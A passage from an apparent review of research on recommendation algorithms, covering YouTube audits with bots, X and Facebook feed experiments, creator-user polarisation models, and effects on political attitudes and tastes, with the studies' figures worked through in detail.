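An earlier study by Hosseinmardi's group found a strong correlation between people's political tastes on and off YouTube, according to the Penn Computational Social Science Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. If recommendations created the appetite for extreme videos, one would expect people to watch more of them on YouTube than their habits elsewhere suggest. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues paired survey answers with the browsing records of 1,181 people. They found that exposure to extremist channels was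 heavily concentrated among a small group who already had high levels of gender and racial resentment, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What drives people to extremist YouTube videos?* (2022). Demand can also persist after a platform closes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite work on Parler, a right-wing social network whose users found similar conspiratorial content elsewhere after it shut down.

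None of this rules out the possibility that years of earlier recommendations contributed to a person's resentment in the survey or their taste for certain websites.

People also sort themselves when they choose whom to follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature using sock puppets, which are automated accounts that pose as users. Sock puppets that ignored the feature ended up with more homogeneous networks than those that followed its recommendations. The same review cites an audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos in which Twitter's ranked feed instead narrowed the content shown, increasing exposure to niche partisan accounts and reducing exposure to bipartisan sources.

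Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform to see how much of this sorting would happen without sophisticated ranking. It has 500 users, each played by a language model with a biography based on a respondent to an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, one user can post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Each timeline has five posts from accounts the user follows and five from accounts the user doesn't follow.

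The measure of sorting is the number of follows across party lines minus the number within a party, divided by the total. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a party. Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

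This platform selects strangers' posts by how often other users have reposted them, which is a simple form of engagement ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg describe it as having no recommendation algorithm. A version that shows strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test of the bottom-up account. In that version, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, so the ranking had caused much of the inequality in followers, but sorting by party did not fall.

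The link between partisanship and influence became stronger in the chronological version. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more in an unfiltered feed. The change could also be statistical, because when early luck decides who gets most of the followers, it hides the effects of all other factors, including partisanship.

They tested five other changes in deliberately extreme forms. Showing people more posts from the other party had little effect, because the simulated users kept engaging with their own side. Promoting posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning reduced within-party follows only to about 87%, and concentrated attention on fewer posts. No change to the ranking removed the party divide in this simulation. However, a language model told to act as a Republican may follow other Republicans more reliably than a real Republican would. Two other models produced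 the same broad patterns, but they may share that bias.

### Real viewers and bots on YouTube

To separate a viewer's choices from the recommender's, Hosseinmardi and colleagues took the viewing histories of 125 real people from an American panel and gave each history to four bots. Most of the 125 watched a lot of far-right content. (Such histories made up only about 1% of the full sample, so the researchers selected them deliberately.)

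All four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a fixed rule. One clicked the top video in the sidebar, one clicked a random video from the sidebar, and one clicked a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real person had. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half. A separate test with far-left videos instead gave similar results. The difference did not change over the 60 videos.

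The experiment also helps to explain why people who watch several far-right videos in a row go on to watch more of them, a pattern found in earlier research. The real viewers did so, but bots with the same viewing history moved towards milder content when they followed the recommendations. The binge therefore reflected what the person wanted to watch next, and YouTube's recommendations didn't cause the later viewing.

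A second experiment measured how long a partisan history affects the feed. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Within roughly 30 videos, the sidebar looked like that of someone with no far-right history. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. A far-right history of 120 videos slowed the homepage's recovery but not the sidebar's. In the coupled equations, this measures how quickly the system's estimate e(t) changes when there is no user taste x(t) to resist the switch, since bots have none.

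Simpler audits have produced more alarming numbers. Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* reports that 36.1% of sock puppets across the political spectrum, and 40% of far-right ones, received recommendations from problematic channels. YouTube therefore recommended such channels to many accounts with no far-right history, but we can't tell from these figures whether people choosing for themselves would have come across more or fewer of them. To find out, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared each rule-following bot with a real person.

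The results apply to desktop viewing after the 2019 changes. The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the researchers scored whole channels rather than individual videos.

### Narrower but not more extreme

*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* summarises a study by Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) in which YouTube's recommendations became narrower without becoming more extreme. The data are from autumn 2020, and Brown and colleagues released a preprint with much the same findings in 2022.

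Researchers recruited 1,639 American YouTube users, who installed a browser plug-in and logged in to their own accounts. Each started from one of 24 videos. Some then clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others had to follow a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than everyone else when participants chose freely, but the difference disappeared when participants followed a rule. Brown and colleagues call such a difference between groups an echo chamber, and conclude that it was mild and came mainly from users' behaviour.

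They also found what they call rabbit holes, in which recommendations resemble the video now playing. These appeared under both conditions, so the recommender produced them without help from the user's choices. Only the two most recent videos had much effect on the next recommendations, which fits the bot experiment, where older videos soon stopped affecting the sidebar.

As people followed more recommendations, the range of ideologies they were shown narrowed, and the average moved towards moderately conservative content for both Democrats and Republicans. For example, on a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), a user's first recommendations might run from −0.5 to 0.5 and later ones from 0.1 to 0.3, which would make the feed both narrower and less extreme.

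Brown and colleagues' participants were volunteers in a single session, so the study can't show what months of recommendations do. Its results are compatible with the bot experiment, because a move towards moderately conservative videos would bring a far-right viewer closer to the centre but take a liberal away from their own side. The bottom-up account explains the gap between the parties in this study, but not the drift that both parties shared.

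### How much a like changes the feed

Users influence a feed only through the actions the platform records, and platforms treat the same action very differently. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, measured this with 80 new accounts on each of three platforms. After liking some cooking content as a starting point, most accounts performed one kind of action five times on a topic (American football, elections or fitness), while control accounts did nothing. The table shows the average increase in the topic's share of the homepage compared with the control accounts, in percentage points.

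| Action, repeated five times | YouTube | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the topic | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Open a video or post | 17.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Like or upvote it | 21.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Follow a creator or user | 4.3 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Join a community | not tested | 0.4 | 21.7 |

On YouTube, an account had to open a video before liking it, and the like added only about four points to the effect of watching. Someone who watches a video out of curiosity therefore sends most of the signal that a fan sends. Subscribing to a channel, a more deliberate statement of interest, had a much smaller effect.

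The effect of liking posts also depended on their topic. On YouTube, liking election videos raised politics' share of recommendations by 34 percentage points. On X, liking political posts had no detectable effect, while liking fitness posts raised fitness's share by six points. Habib and colleagues conclude that X gave politics lower priority. A person on X in mid-2024 could therefore have shown a strong interest in politics and seen little change in their feed, because the platform decided how much weight to give that interest.

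### When creators adapt as well

Creators make a feed narrower if they all chase the same audience. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, model users and creators who adapt to each other. They extend Dean and Morgenstern's model of biased assimilation by giving each creator a style, v, which is an arrow like the user's taste, u. In each round, the system shows every user one creator, and both sides adjust:

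user: u + η₁·f·v

creator: v + η₂·(average of ±u over everyone who saw the creator)

The model then rescales each arrow to length 1, as before. The constants η₁ and η₂ set the speed of change. The factor f is positive if the user likes the creator (their arrows are less than 90 degrees apart) and negative otherwise. The sign in the second line follows the same rule, so creators turn towards users who like them and away from those who don't.

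A user and a creator who keep meeting end up pointing the same way if they start 80 degrees apart, and in opposite directions if they start 100 degrees apart. When everyone can meet everyone, users and creators all stop moving only once they form a single group or two opposite ones.

Lin and colleagues prove that the system gets there from almost any start, provided that tastes and styles change slowly enough and each creator always has at least some fixed probability p of reaching each user. From almost any state, some run of T rounds leads to one or two tight groups. With m users, that run has a probability of at least p^(mT), and once the groups have formed they never break up. The chance of escaping this fate for K such runs is therefore at most

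(1 − p^(mT))^K

which goes to 0 as K grows.

The proof doesn't show that polarisation happens within any realistic time. With the main simulation's settings, its bound on the probability of a single round is about 10⁻²⁵⁷. The evidence on speed comes from the simulations, where 100 users and 50 creators with ten-dimensional tastes polarised completely within 1,000 rounds.

Common diversity rules fail in the model. Reserving some of the feed for random creators, or rewarding variety in the ranking, leads to more meetings between users and creators who are far apart, and those meetings drive both groups towards the same two poles. In a simulation that started from real film ratings, a stronger reward for variety left the system more polarised.

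Top-k truncation has the opposite effect. The system shows each user only the k creators who match them best, so users never see creators who are far from them, and the two can't push each other away. A stable arrangement of n creators can have as many as n/k groups, rounded down, which is five groups for 50 creators and k = 10. The table gives the main simulation's results for different values of k. Polarisation is the average absolute cosine between two creators' styles, and equals 1 when all the styles lie in the same direction or its opposite.

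| k | Polarisation among creators | Variety in one user's feed | Match between feed and taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no truncation) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With k = 10, each user is in a filter bubble with almost no variety, and these bubbles preserve several distinct kinds of content across the platform. Users may lose little from truncation, since the variety it removes is the roughly 12% of recommendations that would otherwise come from the opposite camp, which they dislike.

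The low polarisation score of 0.27 at k = 1 should be interpreted with some caution. Fifty random directions in ten dimensions would score the same, so these creators ended up as spread out as they began. Some may have kept their original style only because the system showed them to nobody, which left them with no audience to adapt to.

Like the user-tampering simulation, this model depends on the assumption that unwelcome content repels people. Lin and colleagues also found that polarisation falls when part of each user's taste never changes, which may help explain why real platforms are less divided than the theorem predicts.

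The model supports parts of both accounts. Users and creators produce polarisation by each following their own interests, without anyone in the model wanting it. But the platform's choice of k determines whether two groups or many survive.

### Push and pull

Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, ask a narrower question, which is who directs a person's attention at a given moment. They describe three parties: a user, a platform, and an advocate such as an advertiser or influencer who wants the user to see something. The value of a feed to the user is

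U = δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + δ₃u₃ + …

where u₁ is the value to the user of the item in first place, and the weights δ shrink further down because people pay less attention there.

Pull is the value the user gets, as a fraction of the most the platform could provide given what it knows about the user's preferences. Push is the same fraction for the advocate.

In a simple example, a feed has three places with weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, a common choice in ranking. The user values a friend's post at 10, a football clip at 6 and a news item at 4. An advert for boots is worth nothing to them, and the advertiser cares only about where the advert appears.

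| Position of the advert | Value to the user | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 15.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Third | 13.8 | 87% | 50% |
| First | 9.3 | 59% | 100% |

Pull and push don't have to add up to 100%, because each is measured against its own maximum. If the user wanted the boots as much as the friend's post, the advert could go first and both measures would be 100%. The user's and the platform's interests conflict only to the extent that they want different items in the same position.

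Both measures use the user's preferences as the platform currently infers them from behaviour. The framework can therefore measure how far a feed serves those preferences, but not where they came from. If a feed has turned someone into a football fan and now shows them football, pull is as high as for a lifelong fan. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that what people choose to attend to may not be good for them.

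### Why there is no percentage split

There is no single answer to what percentage of a narrow feed is due to the platform and what percentage to the user, as a hypothetical case shows. The platform either shows a fixed, balanced feed of football and cooking or fills the feed according to the user's clicks. The user is either indifferent and clicks on half of everything, or is a football fan who clicks on 80% of football videos. The fan's clicks make a click-driven feed 80% football. The table gives clicks on football per 100 videos shown.

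| | Indifferent user | Football fan |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced feed | 25 | 40 |
| Feed that follows clicks | 25 | 64 |

Football clicks rise by 39 from the top left to the bottom right. If we change the feed first, clicks don't rise until the user changes too, so the user seems responsible for the whole increase. If we change the user first, 15 of the extra clicks come from the user and the other 24 from the feed. The platform's share is therefore 0% or 62%, depending on the order. Averaging the two gives 31%, but this is a convention for sharing credit, and no experiment could show it to be correct.

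Drift makes the problem worse. If last year's feed made the user a fan, the platform partly caused the difference between the two columns, but that feed in turn depended on the user's earlier clicks.

A question about the effect of one change does have an answer, provided that it specifies what changes, what the alternative is, where the user starts and how long the change lasts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues answer one such question: over the next 60 videos, how much more partisan content does a person with this history watch than a bot that follows recommendations? They define the viewer's preference as this difference,

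preference = partisanship of the person's viewing − partisanship of the bot's viewing.

The real person chose those videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen, perhaps after years of seeing earlier ones. Subtracting the bot's viewing doesn't remove that influence, so the result doesn't measure what the person would want if YouTube had never recommended anything.

Other studies change the platform and hold the user constant. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) compares the feeds of cloned TikTok accounts that share the same history but use different controls, such as the "Not Interested" button. The experiment on X in the next section randomly varied the feeds of real people, which can also reveal changes in the people themselves.

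An experiment on some of a platform's users misses most of the response from creators, who adapt to their whole audience. In Lin and colleagues' model, truncation preserves many groups because it applies to everyone. If a platform truncated the feeds of 1% of users, creators would still adapt mainly to the other 99%. To measure the full effect, the platform would have to vary the rule between largely separate communities that have their own creators and users, such as countries with different languages.

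## Do recommendation algorithms change political attitudes?

Several research teams have varied people's feeds at random and then asked about their politics. For a feed and a person's beliefs to form a loop, three things have to happen:

- What people watch or click on changes what the system recommends.
- What the system recommends changes what they believe.
- Their changed beliefs change what they watch or click on.

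The experiments in this section show that viewing changes recommendations, and two of them show that recommendations change attitudes. None separately tests whether changed beliefs alter engagement, so none shows the full feedback loop. This last effect is hard to isolate, since a person whose feed fills with conservative posts may click on more of them simply because there are more to click on, whether or not their views have changed. A researcher could isolate it by changing beliefs outside the platform, for instance with a randomly assigned documentary, and then checking whether people's clicks and recommendations changed.

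### A loop in viewing on YouTube

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) measured a loop between recommendations and viewing. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users, who installed a browser extension for four weeks, and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. In weeks 2 and 3, the extension played news videos to one group in a hidden tab, one every ten minutes while the browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change.

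The table gives news as a share of all videos for the group with the hidden tab.

| | Week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

The hidden videos doubled the share of news in the recommendations, and people then watched more news. In the control group, news stayed at about 4% of viewing. The banner had no detectable effect. The recommendations also became less partisan. On a scale where positive numbers are conservative, the average political slant of videos recommended to very conservative users fell from 0.35 to 0.24.

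In week 4, with the hidden videos switched off, people watched half as much news as before, although YouTube still recommended it just as often. If two weeks of news had given people a lasting taste for it, viewing should have fallen less. But Yu and colleagues note that week 4 fell at Christmas or New Year for most participants, when there is less news and people may want less of it.

They also estimated the strength of each half of the loop from one day to the next. A rise of one percentage point in news recommendations led to a rise of 0.16 points in news viewing, and a rise of one point in viewing led to a rise of 0.02 points in recommendations. Together, these estimates imply that an extra point of recommended news adds only 0.0032 points to later recommendations after one full loop. This positive feedback is very weak, but the effect could be larger over months because both habits and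 recommendations carry over from day to day.

A survey at the end of week 3 found no effect of the extra news on political participation, judgements of true and false claims, support for democratic norms or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party compared with one's own. This null result is less certain than the results for viewing, because Yu and colleagues related people's answers to how many news videos they had watched, which was partly their own choice. Balanced news also wouldn't obviously move people's opinions in any particular direction.

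### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, while "For you" showed a ranked selection that included posts from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each one to the chronological or the algorithmic feed, and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

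Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% had used the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the raw averages. "Republican priorities" is a score for how closely a person's priorities match issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

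| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

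Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the priority they gave to Republican issues by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also raised opposition to the Trump investigations by 5.5 points and unfavourable views of Zelensky by 7.4 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

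The algorithm had no detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues' combined measure of the two changed by 0.004 standard deviations. The algorithm did change people's opinions on Ukraine and the Trump investigations.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The political index moved 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The published figures imply an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal of 0.12. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants, so a lack of data can't explain the difference.

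The results don't fit the models in which the algorithm reinforces each user's existing leaning. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. For Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, whereas a feed that amplified each user's leaning would have lowered it. However, the algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side, and the change in attitudes seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. But the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

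Because the experiment compares two whole feeds, it can't show why X promoted conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sees the shift as a by-product of ranking by engagement. Gauthier and colleagues also mention the platform owner's preferences as a possible influence.

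### How following an account could make the change last

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. Users then follow some of these accounts, whose posts start to appear in their chronological feed too. They still follow those accounts after the algorithm is switched off.

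Suppose someone follows 50 accounts that post equally often, and four of them belong to conservative activists. The activists write 8% of the posts in her chronological feed. She switches to the algorithmic feed and, over seven weeks, follows six more conservative activists. If she then switches back, activists write 10 out of every 56 posts in her feed, or 18%. A long-standing user of the algorithmic feed may have followed the same six accounts years ago, so activists would also write 18% of the posts he sees after switching to the chronological feed. An experiment would find an effect of switching the algorithm on and none of switching it off, although the algorithm had changed both people's feeds.

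This is hysteresis, but it works differently from the football campaign in the first section, where the user's own taste crossed a threshold and then sustained itself. In this case, the list of followed accounts keeps the exposure going, and the user's opinion may depend only on what she currently reads. If so, unfollowing the six activists would undo the change, which would not happen if her opinion had become self-sustaining.

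The records of 2,387 participants who shared their account names support part of this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm followed a larger number of conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not a larger number of liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

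A smaller group let a browser extension record their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching on the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in their chronological feeds by 9.0 percentage points. The algorithm's own selection added about three points, which suggests that people's new follows mattered more. But the 9.0-point estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.5.

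### Did the two groups differ from the start?

Gauthier and colleagues assigned the feeds at random, but participants had chosen their own starting feeds. The effect of switching the algorithm on was therefore measured in people who had opted out of the default, and the effect of switching it off was measured in people who had kept it. Perhaps people who choose a chronological feed react more strongly to unfamiliar posts, and people who keep the default would react weakly to a switch in either direction. If so, the results would look the same without hysteresis.

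The groups differed somewhat. Of those who began on the chronological feed, 63% had a college education and 73% used X for hard news, compared with 56% and 68% of the others. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the results held. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen, and found that the effect didn't vary significantly with the predicted choice. They acknowledge that neither check can correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

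The averages in the table also roughly fit a lasting effect of the algorithm, because people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which are roughly alike. For example, 40.9% of those who had just switched to the algorithm were unfavourable to Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along. If the starting groups were simply different kinds of people, this match would be a coincidence. But these are raw averages, and a lasting effect would explain the match only if seven weeks on the algorithm had the same effect as what may have been years of use.

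The chronological group was also probably not entirely unexposed, since the algorithmic feed is the default and many of them had probably used it before switching away. If the feed's effects last, we need to explain why these people's attitudes could still change. The 2023 algorithm may have promoted different accounts from earlier versions. Alternatively, the effects may take longer than seven weeks to fade, in which case switching the algorithm off would also reverse them, but slowly.

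Following the same people through both feed changes would be a better test. Researchers could move chronological users to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, then return a random half to the chronological feed. If the change in opinions persists because users followed new accounts, removing those follows for some of the returning users should reverse it.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested only the removal of an algorithm. During the 2020 American election, they moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a reverse-chronological one. They found that the change substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms, increased the amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw on both, and reduced the amount of uncivil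 content they saw on Facebook.

Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Nor did attitudes change in related experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

If people on Facebook also keep the friends and pages that its algorithm once led them to, this null result is weak evidence about the algorithm's original effect, and it doesn't show that there was one. Gauthier and colleagues found new follows on X, but that doesn't establish that Facebook's algorithm changed people's connections in the same way or in the same political direction. A simpler explanation for the null result is that the effects of more untrustworthy content and less incivility in the feed could have offset each other.

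Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether indirectly support persistence, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But deactivation also removes friends' posts and groups and frees up time for other activities, so the result can't be attributed to the feed.

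### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looks like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants answered a survey and, a week later, watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose each subsequent video from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

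Half the participants saw balanced recommendations, with two videos on each side of the issue. The others saw slanted recommendations, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the opposite side. Each choice therefore affects the next set of recommendations, which creates a small feedback loop within the session.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but by no more than the change in the videos on offer would produce by itself. Compared with balanced recommendations, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos and conservatives chose 12 points fewer liberal videos. A person choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. After a liberal first video, that person's chance of choosing a liberal video would be 75%, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%, because choosing the one opposing video makes the next recommendations slant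 the other way. These chances average about 62%, compared with 50% under balanced recommendations.

Attitudes hardly moved. On an index from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and Liu and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 further to the right and caused a shift of 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

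One reason for the weak effect is that the treatment changed what people watched so little. People chose at most four videos, so a shift of 6 to 12 points amounts to between a quarter and half of one video per person. The videos themselves could change attitudes. Moderates whose first video was liberal ended up with different attitudes from those whose first video was conservative, and the gap was two or three times the smallest change the researchers could reliably detect. The null result therefore applies to a modest change in the mix of recommendations and doesn't show that political videos have no effect.

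The fourth experiment tested a stronger treatment, in which participants couldn't choose their videos and watched a sequence about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Liu and colleagues again report no substantial polarising effect. They don't rule out effects over months or years, or among a small number of vulnerable people.

### Removing hostile posts from X

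The experiments so far changed feeds in broad ways, such as their order or the balance between two sides. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint whose final version appeared in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted only one kind of post. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to re-rank the participants' "For You" feeds on X. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers treated a post with at least four of these features as hostile.

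After three days without changes, the extension re-ranked the feeds for seven days. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
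|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, in surveys placed in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and those for the final survey barely exclude zero. But warmth changed by similar amounts in opposite directions in the two experiments, as one would expect if hostile posts affect it. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes to about three years' growth in hostility between the parties. They measured warmth the day after the experiment, so the comparison doesn't mean that the effect would last.

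Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 while people were reading a less hostile feed and rose by about the same amount while they were reading a more hostile one. The effects on emotions were no longer significant in the later survey.

The experiment shows that a feed's content can affect people's attitudes, but not that engagement makes the feed hostile. Piccardi and colleagues describe such a feedback loop as a hypothesis. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could still put more hostile posts in the feed, because it would promote political posts in general.

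There was also little sign that changed attitudes altered engagement. Participants shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Those shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the differences in likes, visits and time spent weren't significant either.

### How null results and effects can both be right

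The table sets the five sets of results side by side.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; none on polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | algorithm off | 7 weeks | none detected |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | algorithm off | during the 2020 election campaign | none detected |
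| Liu and colleagues, imitation of YouTube | slanted instead of balanced recommendations | 23 minutes on average | mostly none; 0.03 and 0.05 on a 0–1 index in two groups |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | about 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Yu and colleagues, YouTube | more balanced news | 2 weeks | none detected |

The length of exposure does not by itself explain why some experiments find an effect and others don't. Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week, while Yu and colleagues found none after two. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, so a 23-minute session is long for this kind of research. But such short experiments measure a video's immediate persuasive effect. They can't detect effects that build up slowly, such as those of following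 new accounts, and they may detect some that fade within a week.

The size and direction of a change to the feed seem to matter more than how long it lasts. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all of one kind of post that they expected to cause hostility. The other teams made changes that had mixed political content or affected only a small part of what people saw.

Prior exposure can hide an effect because people who have used an algorithm for years may already have changed as much as they will. In the anchored model of the third section, for example, showing a user more of the same articles has no further effect once their opinion has settled, even though the feed helped determine where it settled. In that model, though, a balanced feed would pull the opinion back, so a null result from switching off the algorithm needs a further explanation, such as followed accounts that keep the feed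 from becoming balanced.

An experiment can also miss a small effect by chance. The effect of switching on X's algorithm, 0.12 standard deviations, has a standard error of about 0.043. If the true effect were half as large, an experiment of the same size would fail to find a significant result about 71% of the time. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube-like study, acknowledges practical limits to the effects that academic experiments can detect.

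The platforms also differ. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists in the summer of 2023, and a platform that promoted both sides equally, or showed little politics, might not shift average opinion. Even for X, the result comes from one version of the ranking system, which the company can change at any time.

Finally, the experiments measured different attitudes. Party loyalty is usually more stable than an opinion on a criminal investigation in the news. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm left feelings about the parties unchanged, while Piccardi and colleagues changed them by altering the amount of hostility in the same platform's feed. X's own algorithm may not differ enough in hostility from a chronological feed to have that effect. A shift in opinion also need not be polarisation. If everyone became 5 points less favourable to Zelensky, Democrats and Republicans would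 be as far apart as before.

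## Do recommenders change tastes and habits?

Most of what people see in a feed is not political. A recommender may also influence what music they enjoy, what they watch in the evening and how late they stay up. Studies of these effects measure three things that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a platform fills Maria's feed with baking videos for a month. She watches more baking because there is more of it to watch, which is a change in exposure. She may also get used to opening the app in bed and still do so a month later, which is a change in habit. Or she may come to like baking more than gardening, and so choose a baking magazine over a gardening one at the newsagent's. Only the last is a change in preference. Each change can happen without the others, and Maria may keep opening the app in bed even after she stops enjoying it.

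### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many shops and streaming services show people a predicted rating before they choose. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether that prediction affects people's own ratings. In the first two, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the system's displayed rating influenced theirs. The effect was linear over the range tested. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so it wasn't simply the result of seeing a number.

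In a hypothetical case, a viewer who would have given a programme 3.5 stars sees a prediction of 4.5. If the prediction makes up 30% of the viewer's rating, the viewer gives the programme 3.8. The system then records 3.8 as the viewer's taste, although its own prediction raised the rating by 0.3 stars. If the viewer rated the programme again after seeing 3.8, the new rating would be 3.59, so repeated ratings would correct the error. But most people rate a programme only once, and the system also uses the inflated rating to predict what else they will like.

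These experiments measured only a momentary change in stated preference. The viewer may have had a vague impression of the programme and used the displayed number to choose a star rating, without becoming any more likely to watch the next episode. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk on related experiments, reports that displayed recommendations also affected how much people were willing to pay. Willingness to pay is stronger evidence than a rating because it concerns what people would give up for the item.

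### Music and films over time

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, looked for slower changes. In a 12-week study, 110 people in Southern Europe received daily recommendations of varied electronic music, a genre they didn't know well or particularly like. They became more open to listening to it. This shift towards variety is closer to a change in taste than a rise in clicks would be.

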